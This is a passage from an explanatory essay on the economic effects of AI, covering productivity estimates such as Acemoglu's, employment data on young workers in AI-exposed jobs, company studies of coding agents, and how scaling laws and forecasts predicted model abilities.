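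The time saved also depends on how much of the working week the exposed tasks take. If half of a job's tasks are exposed and take half of the week, halving their time saves 25% of the week. If they take a tenth of the week, it saves 5%. Two occupations with the same exposure and time saving can still differ in how much demand grows when prices fall. The human raters classed both tax preparers and web designers as fully exposed when exposure included the use of additional software. A household needs one tax return a year whatever the price, but a shop that could not afford a website may buy one when the price falls.

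### Acemoglu's estimate

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025; draft circulated in April 2024) uses exposure ratings to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy's total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital that go into it. It applies a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain is approximately the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on them. For example, if tasks that account for 5% of all costs become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 1% fewer resources.

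Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, lists Acemoglu's inputs in round numbers:

- Tasks that earn about 20% of US wages are exposed to language models, based on the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.
- It would pay to automate about 23% of the exposed tasks. This figure comes from a study of computer vision.
- AI saves about 30% of the labour cost of those tasks.
- Labour makes up about half of their total cost.

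The product is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.0069,

or about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil arrives at 0.8% because a 15% fall in cost allows 17.6% more output for the same money. The draft's own figure was 0.71%, and Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) pointed out that this is only 0.07% a year. The blog considered 0.71 percentage points plausible, without accepting that so small a gain would take a decade.

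Acemoglu thought even 0.7% was probably too high. The trials behind the cost savings covered tasks that are easy to learn, such as writing a program that has to pass twelve visible tests. In these tasks, success is clear and depends in a simple way on what the worker does. Success in diagnosing a patient or hiring someone depends on much more context, and there may be no objective measure of it for a model to learn from. Allowing for such harder tasks reduced the estimate to less than 0.55%.

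The calculation multiplies its inputs, so the inputs that could change the most matter most. Replacing the 30% saving with Peng's 55.8% raises the result to only 1.3%. With the saving kept at 30%, the result would be 3% if it were profitable to automate all the exposed tasks instead of 23% of them. It would be 7.5% if half of all tasks were also exposed, which is roughly the share Eloundou and colleagues found when they included additional software. A better coding trial would therefore hardly have changed Acemoglu's conclusion, but a better estimate of how much work AI will reach could change it tenfold. The 23% is a particularly weak input because the cost of installing a camera system in a bakery or a factory may have little to do with the cost of using a chatbot.

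### The objection that AI will not stand still

Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, accepted the sum as a reasonable estimate for technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better", but he objected to using it as a ten-year forecast. The exposure ratings describe what people thought models like those of early 2023 could do, or could soon do with extra software. Erdil expected that by 2034 AI would do many tasks that the models of 2025 could not do at all.

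As evidence, Erdil reproduced a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, from an article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The table omits programming, mathematics and answering questions. Anyone who used it to estimate the economic effect of AI in 2025 would have left out most of what people now use AI for. Erdil also expected science to be more open to automation than physical work, because evolution has not made people highly efficient at science, whereas Eloundou and colleagues had found that occupations requiring scientific skills were less exposed.

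Progress in coding systems since 2022 supports Erdil's objection as far as ability is concerned. The 2023 ratings were made before agents could work for hours on a large program. However, ability affects only some of the inputs. A more capable model can raise the share of exposed tasks and the saving on each, but whether using it pays also depends on prices, the cost of changing how a firm works, and who is liable for mistakes.

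*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different criticism, that Acemoglu set out to judge claims about AI's effect on the whole economy but excluded the most important channels. Hulten's theorem measures savings on tasks that people already do, so it would miss a new medicine that AI helped to discover or a general acceleration of research. Acemoglu stated explicitly that his result holds as long as AI's effects come from cost savings on tasks, but many people quote the 0.7% without that condition.

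### Larger estimates

Goldman Sachs expected AI to raise annual productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for a decade. Compounded, that would make the economy 16% more productive, compared with 0.7% in Acemoglu's calculation. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth that range from 0.1% to 30%. It reports a 25-fold gap between Acemoglu's 0.71% and the 18% growth in a scenario by the economist Anton Korinek, but the 0.71% is a ten-year total and the 18% is an annual rate. The gap between the annual rates is about 250-fold.

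Such forecasts are hard to compare because they come from different models. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put them on a common scale. In their model, tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so that slow tasks hold back fast ones. The user chooses how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it improves each task and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. They give results for three sets of choices:

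| Scenario | National income in 2030, compared with no AI | Forecasts of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Acemoglu (slightly lower) and the OECD |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and the Penn Wharton Budget Model |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Models of AI that matches people at most work |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other occupations, such as construction, are 34% higher than without AI, because cheap cognitive work makes physical work more valuable.

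The paper comes from an institute of Anthropic, a company that sells AI, and it attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. But it shows that the same economic model can give 1.6% or 32%, depending mostly on the assumptions about AI rather than on a disagreement about economics.

### Why measured gains arrive late

Economists could estimate the eventual gain correctly and still not know when it will appear. Electric power stations began selling current in the early 1880s, but the large rise in American factory productivity came in the 1920s. Factories had been built around a central steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The big gain came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work.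 That required new buildings, new skills and managers who had worked out how to use them.

Electricity took 40 years to integrate and computers took 20, according to AI Frontiers. Eloundou and colleagues call language models a general-purpose technology, meaning one that, like electricity and computers, spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. They expected that language models, like those earlier technologies, would have their full effect only after firms made costly changes to how they work.

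During such a period, official statistics can show productivity falling. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns five of them to reorganising its work around AI. Its sales fall by 5%, and so does its measured productivity, because the statistics don't count the new procedures and skills as output. If the reorganisation succeeds, the same 100 people might later produce 10% more than at the start, and measured productivity would rise steeply. Part of that rise is the return on the earlier investment. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph.

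The J-curve explains how a useful technology can at first leave measured productivity unchanged or even lower it. It can't show that AI is such a technology, because a firm that wastes five people's time on a useless reorganisation has the same dip in measured productivity. To distinguish useful investment from waste early on, researchers would need to measure what firms spend on reorganising and whether the firms that started first are already doing better.

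Korinek and colleagues face the same problem. Nearly all the differences between their scenarios arise after 2027, so the small effects in the economic data so far fit both a lasting modest effect and the start of an extreme one.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put slow diffusion at the centre of their general view of AI. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that its effects will come through the same slow process as those of other powerful technologies, and they compare it to electricity. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan, divides that process into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as language models, and companies build products on it, such as a code editor with AI. Individuals then start to use these products, and finally organisations and laws adapt.

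Each stage has its own speed limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better model removes few of them. The limits they list in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* include building products, changing how organisations work and dealing with regulation. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their restatement of September 2025, points out that hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's "thinking" models nearly a year after their release, though anyone who paid could have done so. Their example of slow change in organisations is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious cost.

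They therefore expect slow economic effects even if abilities keep improving rapidly, so neither a new record on a coding benchmark nor a disappointing model is evidence about whether they are right. Firms and public bodies reorganising much faster than they did for electricity or computers would be evidence against their view.

One possible reason to expect this is that AI could help with the reorganising. AI Frontiers notes that AI may automate regulatory paperwork and speed up official approvals, which neither steam nor electricity could do. That could well shorten some delays. But an air traffic authority has to agree on a new system with airlines, unions and politicians, and faster paperwork doesn't resolve their disagreements.

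### When AI does the research

The models with the fastest growth depend on the production of new ideas, which ordinary diffusion leaves out. Once someone finds a better chip design, every factory can use it, so a steady supply of ideas can keep incomes growing. Until now, that supply has depended on the number of human researchers. If AI can do research, the supply depends on computing power, which a richer and more advanced economy can expand much faster than its population.

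A simple version of the argument fits in one formula. Let *N* be the stock of ideas, *R* the amount of research and *β* a number for how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of ideas is then proportional to

*R* / *N*<sup>*β*</sup>.

If people do all the research, *R* grows only as fast as the number of researchers, and the increasing difficulty of research limits growth. If AI does the research, better technology also increases *R*. Suppose each doubling of *N* makes research half as productive (*β* = 1). If the doubling also triples the amount of research, *N* grows one and a half times as fast as before, and each further doubling speeds up growth again. If it increases research by only half, growth slows by a quarter. Which case applies depends on numbers that nobody has yet measured for AI researchers.

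In the model by Korinek and colleagues, automated research raises output per worker by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical tasks that AI doesn't speed up, such as running laboratory equipment. They call this a probable lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation can reinforce each other. Korinek also co-authored a 2026 model in which research does lead to explosive growth, so the result depends on what the model includes.

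The crucial assumption is how much of the work AI can't do. Applying the calculation for the programmer's job to research shows why. If AI does 90% of research work instantly and people or machines do the other 10% at the old speed, research becomes at most ten times faster. At 99% the limit is a hundred times, and at 100% there is no limit. Small differences in assumptions about the last few percent therefore lead to very large differences in predicted growth. Models with explosive growth assume that AI will eventually do nearly all of the necessary work, including improving AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

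Their reply is more convincing for hospitals and air traffic control than for AI laboratories. Much of a laboratory's work is programming, and it can start using a new coding agent the day it is finished, without a regulator's approval or retraining a profession. It is still limited by computing power, the time experiments take and the judgement of which ones to run. AI research could therefore speed up considerably while most of the economy changes slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such middle positions risk being inconsistent, because the two views rest on different accounts of how technology affects society. But laboratories and hospitals face different obstacles, and Korinek and colleagues' model already combines rapid automation of cognitive work with slow progress wherever physical work is needed.

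## What company records and employment data show

Software companies can start using a new coding agent as soon as it comes out, and they keep a record of every change to their code. If AI has sped up any kind of work, those records should show it early. The records cover thousands of people doing their ordinary jobs, which few of the randomised trials did. But the tools were not assigned at random, so researchers have to estimate what the same people would have done without them.

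### Microsoft's rollout of coding agents

In January 2026 many Microsoft engineers began using two coding agents, Claude Code from Anthropic and Copilot CLI from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January merged 24.0% more pull requests over the following 16 weeks than they would have without the agents (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

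To estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the agents, they randomly divided a sample of engineers who never used either agent into ten groups and calculated how many each group merged per person per day. They then fitted a model to predict the adopters' daily figure from those of the ten groups, using data from the 461 days before the rollout. The estimated effect is the difference between what the adopters actually merged after 5 January and what the model predicted from the non-adopters' figures. Holidays and company-wide deadlines affect both adopters and non-adopters, so the comparison removes their effect.

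The comparison does not remove the effects of events that affected only the adopters. An engineer who started a large new project in January might have tried an agent that week and also merged more changes for months afterwards. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked the method by pretending that the rollout had taken place on 6 October 2025, and found a difference of −1.1% (−10.6% to +8.6%). The adopters' output was therefore not already rising relative to their colleagues' in the autumn. This makes it hard to attribute the 24% to keen engineers being more productive anyway, but it can't rule out an effect from new work that began in January. The estimate also covers only people who took up an agent in the first week, and colleagues who needed persuading may gain less.

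A second analysis compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50.1% more when they used it on five days or more. Cause could run in either direction, since engineers who code more in a given week have more reasons to use the agent and more changes to merge. Murphy-Hill and colleagues called this result an association for a similar reason.

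Copilot had been in Microsoft engineers' code editors for several years, so the 24% gain came from adding agents to older AI tools. The 26% gain in the Copilot trials of 2022 and 2023 came from adding Copilot to ordinary software. Because the baselines differ, the tools could have improved even though the two gains are similar. If both gains applied to the same engineer, output would be 1.26 × 1.24, or 1.56 times what it was before these tools existed.

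Output here means merged pull requests. Counting them rewards small, frequent changes and misses any added complexity that somebody has to deal with later. The extra changes may also be worth less than the old ones. One engineer said an agent had made it possible to split a huge test project into five files, a job the engineer would never have taken on before. The split is useful, but it evidently wasn't worth the time it used to take. Suppose an engineer used to make ten changes a month, each taking two days and worth at least two days' work. If an agent adds 2.4 changes a month that are each worth less than two days' work, the count rises by 24% but the value rises by less. Value could also rise faster than the count if engineers used agents to make the same changes more thoroughly.

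The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents, Copilot CLI, and disclosed that this may have shaped their questions and interpretation. The gain was 24.9% in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and 11.4% in weeks when they used Claude Code. Engineers were not randomly assigned to a tool, so the difference may reflect who used each one and for what.

### Estimates from public code

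Researchers outside a company usually can't see who used AI, so they have to infer it from the code. Daniotti and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions on GitHub. By the end of 2024, it attributed about 30% of American contributors' functions to AI. By comparing the same programmers at different times, they estimate that this rate of use increases code contributions by 2.4%. The comparison controls for lasting differences in skill, but not for a change of job that affects both a programmer's use of AI and their output. The program also misclassifies some functions, and random errors tend to push the estimated effect towards zero. The true gain may therefore be larger than 2.4%, by an unknown amount.

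Epoch AI estimated, in hours, the output of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex repository. (The repository holds the code for a coding agent that shares its name with OpenAI's 2021 model.) Three language models read each merged pull request and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce it without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. In the third quarter of 2025, 0.7% of the days on which somebody contributed contained at least 24 hours' worth of such work, compared with 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If the estimates are right, AI must have done some of the work on those days, because no engineer can do 24 hours of work in a day without help.

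The estimates are rough, however. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. If the models overestimate by a factor of two, a day's work estimated at 24 hours would take 12, which a person can work in a day without AI. The rise in the share is more reliable than its level, because a constant overestimate would not make the share rise. But the share may also have risen because contributors took on larger jobs or worked longer days, and Epoch AI had no comparison group that worked without AI.

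Even accurate estimates would overstate the time saved, because without AI the contributors would have built less, or something simpler, rather than spend 24 hours writing the same code by hand. Epoch AI therefore treats its figures as an upper bound. The figures are also for people who were building a coding agent, who probably know better than most programmers how to use one.

### Users' estimates and counts of finished tasks

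Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, students, founders and managers, asking separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the dashboard hardly matters to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median answers to the three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR had designed two of those questions to produce matching answers, but the answers differed.

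Respondents to a survey like this have to imagine working without AI, and an earlier METR trial had shown how unreliable that can be. Developers in that trial felt faster with AI, but timing their work showed that they were slower. METR's own employees, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people gave answers of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR was able to examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

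Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied to its survey, so enthusiasts may well be overrepresented. The survey is better evidence of what users believe than of what they produce. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. But many employees don't receive the value of their extra output, so even an honest answer is a poor measure of that value.

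Companies can also measure the share of research tasks that their agents finish without help. If that share rises, the agents may have improved, or staff may have learned which tasks to delegate. In an invented example, agents finish 80% of experiment-monitoring tasks and 20% of tasks that require writing new software. If a team's tasks are split evenly between the two, the overall share is 50%. If monitoring grows to three quarters of the tasks, the share rises to 65% without any improvement in the agents.

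Completion rates can also understate how much agents have improved, because people who trust an agent more may give it harder tasks. To tell whether the agents improved or the tasks changed, a company would have to run its newest agents on the earlier tasks. Even if agents completed every task, the company would not know how much sooner the research gets done, since staff still have to choose the experiments, wait for them and check the results.

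### Young workers in exposed jobs

Higher output per programmer can lead to more jobs or fewer, depending on how much more software people buy. The most closely watched evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing over 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million of these workers each month and sorted occupations into five groups using the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. They first published their results in August 2025 and updated them a year later.

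The employment data show no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Since 0.89/1.10 is 0.81, young people's employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups. This 19% is a relative shortfall, not the share of jobs lost. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

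Employers had hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Base pay hardly diverged, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in well-paid technical jobs.

The same pattern is sharper among software developers. Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 20% since ChatGPT's release. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures monthly, also shows modest declines among slightly older developers and growth in the remaining age groups. One would expect this if AI took over the simple, well-described tasks that companies used to give to beginners, while experienced developers spent more of their time specifying and reviewing work.

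Another result supports that reading. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of how people use its model Claude to separate occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work with the model. Young people's employment fell in the first group but not in the second. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce that difference. But jobs whose tasks are easy to hand to a machine may also be easy to standardise or send abroad, so the result does not show that AI was the cause.

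The result also depends on the sample. For young workers from 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, where the confidence interval included zero. Both sources show a gap of around 21 to 23 points in professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The finding is therefore better supported for the kind of firm that employs many programmers than for the whole economy.

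### Interest rates, over-hiring and other causes

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make it more expensive to pay developers now for a product that will earn money in a few years, and a firm can cut costs by not recruiting, without dismissing anyone. In response to an earlier version of the payroll study, Iscenko and Millet (2026) raised the possibility that higher rates had reduced hiring.

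Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation and others by comparing occupations that were similar in some other respect. The table shows the estimated change in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth. The estimates are based on firms with records going back to 2018.

| Other differences between occupations taken into account | Relative change in employment | 95% interval |
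|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the result, but this test is weaker for programmers. It measures an industry's sensitivity to rates by how employment responded to rate changes before 2020, and the industries it identifies as sensitive are mostly those that make or build things, such as construction. It may therefore miss how higher rates affected software firms in 2022. The timing is better evidence against interest rates as the explanation, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

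Comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the estimate in half. The smaller figure is better if graduates had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. But AI may be especially good at what universities teach, since so much of that is written down. In that case, the comparison removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. The payroll data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

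Pandemic over-hiring, the explanation programmers often give, probably doesn't explain all of the fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI. Relative to the least exposed occupations, their employment rose by about 13 points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020, and it has since fallen by about 30. If firms were only undoing a boom, the fall should have ended near the old level, which it reached by late 2022, but it continued for about another 17 points.

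That is a good argument about exposed occupations as a group, but a weaker one about software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated the analysis without computer occupations and got nearly the same result, so a slump in technology hiring does not explain the losses among, for example, young customer service workers. The result doesn't show how much of the fall among young developers comes from over-hiring. A 2022 tax change also stopped software firms from deducting development costs immediately, which made hiring developers less attractive. And in January 2024, when most AI tools for programmers still only suggested code or answered questions, the United States already had fewer software developers than six years earlier, according to ADP Research.

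A general reluctance to hire could also produce much of the pattern by age. Since 2022 American firms have hired and dismissed fewer people, which hardly affects those who already have a job but does affect those looking for their first. Exposed occupations more often require a degree, so they depend more on people who start work at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that the gap also appears in jobs that do not require a degree.

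Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) do not claim to have measured AI's effect. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, they compared workers inside the same firm in the same month and found that the decline among exposed young workers became noticeable only in 2024. They concluded that other causes were at least partly responsible for the earlier fall, and they attributed the steep decline among young developers to several factors.

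### Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not

Exposure ratings describe what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not an employer uses it. If AI is the reason firms hire fewer beginners, the decline should be larger at firms that have adopted it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested this in Denmark. They surveyed workers in eleven exposed occupations, including software development, about their own use of chatbots and their employers' policies, and linked the answers to official records of everyone's pay and hours. In the late-2024 round, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded.

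A Danish study of eleven occupations compared how earnings and hours had changed since ChatGPT's release for workers who adopted chatbots and for similar workers who did not. The estimated differences were close to zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 2%. No occupation showed a significant effect. Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it had in the United States, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not.

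The Danish comparison between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that did not is the most direct evidence against the view that AI caused the decline in young people's jobs, at least up to the end of 2024, when the records stop. But about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them, and encouragement nearly doubled that share, so the comparison captures only the effect of roughly 40 percentage points of extra use. If, hypothetically, chatbots reduced hiring by 5% where everyone used them, hiring at the two groups of workplaces would differ by only about 2%. The comparison might also miss firms that stopped hiring beginners before adopting AI because they expected it to do the work soon.

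Chatbots changed some people's work even though they had no effect on pay. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated average time savings of 3%, far below those in most trials. In the 2024 survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks for the same employer. Some had taken on new tasks such as checking AI output. An employer who gets 3% more work from the same staff has little reason to change their hours or wages.

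Research on American data has found the opposite. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment barely changed. They used résumés and job advertisements. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements capture the use of general tools like chatbots, which firms can use without hiring specialists. But a firm that advertises for AI specialists may be changing its work more deeply than one that only encourages staff to use a chatbot, so both results could be correct.

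### National totals

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale University's Budget Lab studied the whole American labour market. beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reproduces their main findings from October 2025. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but this had begun before generative AI was widely used. Employment and unemployment showed no relation to occupations' exposure to AI. A 2026 follow-up that adjusted for underlying differences between exposed and other occupations again found no relation between exposure and total employment.

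This is consistent with the payroll study, which also found no widespread job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up about 7.4% of employment in the payroll sample, and about 57% of them work in the two most exposed groups of occupations, so these young workers hold about 4.2% of all jobs in the sample. The difference between 10% growth and an 11% decline is 21% of those jobs, or about 0.9% of total employment. A change of that size is hard to see in national totals, which move for many other reasons, but it matters a lot to people looking for their first job.

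*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), an analysis by the French Treasury, concluded that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time had passed and firms were still making only modest use of it. In a survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026) of the Banque de France, the central bank, found that two thirds of firms with 20 or more employees already used generative AI. Only 31% of the users had seen productivity gains so far, though firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

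INSEE (2026), France's statistical office, reported that employment in computer programming fell over two years while value added rose, in both France and the United States. Value added is an industry's sales minus what it pays other firms for supplies. AI would cause this pattern, but it would also appear if the industry had hired too many people and then cut back.

Total employment did not fall in Canada either. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* describes a Statistics Canada study in which employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in occupations at all levels of AI exposure, though more weakly for employees under 30. Weaker growth among young employees suggests an effect of AI only if the weakness is concentrated in exposed occupations, as it was in the American payroll data. Growth was also weaker for Canadian employees without a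 bachelor's degree, which AI would not obviously cause, since exposed jobs more often require a degree.

### Why the systems of 2022 cannot be singled out

Even if AI did cause part of the decline, that would not show what Codex, Copilot or the first ChatGPT did. Let *u*<sub>1</sub> be the share of workers who use the tools of 2022 in a given month and *e*<sub>1</sub> the effect of those tools on employment among their users. Let *u*<sub>2</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> be the same quantities for later tools, and *X* the effect of interest rates and everything else. The change in employment is then roughly

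*G* = *u*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> + *X*.

Payroll records give *G*, but surveys usually give only the total use of AI, *u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>, and *X* is in dispute. More data on *G* alone cannot determine *e*<sub>1</sub>.

The obvious remedy is to look only at months before the later tools existed. For ChatGPT that leaves less than four months, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Few people used any of these tools for work at first, as the slow uptake in Microsoft's own trial of Copilot showed. If 10% of workers in exposed jobs used the tools of 2022 by March 2023, and the tools reduced employment among them by 5% (both figures are invented), employment in those jobs would have fallen by 0.5%. The payroll comparison has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so it could not detect a fall that small.

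By the time many people used AI at work, they were using better systems than those of 2022. Firms also take time to change their hiring. If a manager concluded from a year with Copilot that the team needed fewer beginners, the vacancies might have disappeared in 2024, after the team had moved to a newer model. The decline in the comparison within firms started late, so it could reflect a delayed effect of the early tools or a prompt effect of later ones. A large and immediate effect of the 2022 systems is unlikely.

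The exposure ratings do not help to distinguish between generations of AI systems either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use one set of ratings for the whole period. These were made in 2023 and took into account software that people might build later. An occupation therefore has the same rating in the month ChatGPT was released as in June 2026, when agents could work on a program for hours.

Official statistics add a further delay. Humlum and Vestergaard published their study in March 2026 with pay records up to December 2024, but the firm revenue records available to them ended in 2022. They therefore could not test whether firms that adopted chatbots had sold more, which is the step between a worker's saved time and a change in employment. The latest version of the payroll study, from August 2026, could use American Community Survey data only up to 2024. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026),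 in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, observed that the technology was spreading faster than the usual data collection cycle could track.

Most people also don't use new tools much at first. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 2,361 popular projects that had received pull requests from coding agents between May and July 2025. The median project had only one or two in those three months. The data cover only pull requests labelled as an agent's, so they miss code that programmers generated with AI and submitted under their own names. Even so, employment figures from the summer of 2025 combine a few teams that had reorganised their work around agents with many that had barely tried them.

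Better records will not necessarily solve this. Microsoft could see which engineer used which agent on which day. But shortly after April 2026, the company announced that most engineers would lose Claude Code within about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their study before the switch, after observing the agents for 16 weeks, because they could not have distinguished voluntary changes of tool from compulsory ones afterwards.

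## What forecasters expected and what happened

Employment records arrive years after the tools whose effects they might show, so anyone planning for AI in 2022 needed a forecast. Developers could already predict a model's average error in predicting text very well. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues), which Anthropic released in February 2022, pointed out that this error falls smoothly as developers make the model larger. However, particular abilities can appear suddenly, and users find abilities that the developer did not know about.

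### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

Researchers call the average error the loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of that probability. A scaling law describes how the loss falls as developers increase the computing power, the data and the number of parameters in the right proportions. A simple version is

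*L*(*C*) = (*C*<sub>0</sub>/*C*)<sup>*a*</sup>,

where *C* is the computing power used in training, *C*<sub>0</sub> is a constant and *a* determines how quickly the loss falls. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that *a* was about 0.05 for language models. Since 10<sup>−0.05</sup> is 0.89, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11%.

A company can calculate a larger model's loss before training begins, which helps it decide whether to pay for the model. But customers pay for what a model can do, not for a lower loss. If the loss falls by 11%, from 2.0 to 1.78, the model's typical probability for the right next word rises from about 13.5% to 17%. Nobody can tell from those two numbers whether the model has learned to add.

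Ganguli and colleagues give addition as an example of an ability that improved suddenly as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. In another example, Google's models improved very little at writing programs as they grew a hundredfold, and then a doubling in size raised their success rate from 6% to 13%. Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting such jumps to predicting the weather on a particular day, which is harder than predicting a seasonal average.

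Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. A sum with one wrong digit counts as a complete failure. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *q*<sup>3</sup>. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to values of *q* of 22%, 43% and 93%. The all-or-nothing score hid what the small models were already learning. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, the models' arithmetic improved gradually with size.

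Du and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a threshold, even when the score gives partial credit. Whatever its cause, the jump from 8% to 80% is also real for someone who needs the whole answer right. A bookkeeper, for example, can't use a total with only two of its three digits correct.

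A smoother score is still useful if it helps people predict the jump. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on part of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, using only models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It did this by averaging the logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself. OpenAI added that other abilities remained hard to predict. A developer can therefore sometimes forecast a benchmark score from a series of its smaller models, but outsiders don't have such a series.

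Even a developer can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, had trained GPT-3 further for role-playing, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss anything, so the game gave them general access to GPT-3. Ganguli and colleagues still thought that scaling could help forecast economic value in some cases. In a small experiment, they found that language models got steadily better at recommending products as they grew, although nobody had built them for that. However, someone has to guess a use like this before anyone can measure how performance on it changes with model size.

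### Forecasts made in 2021 for June 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 outside forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

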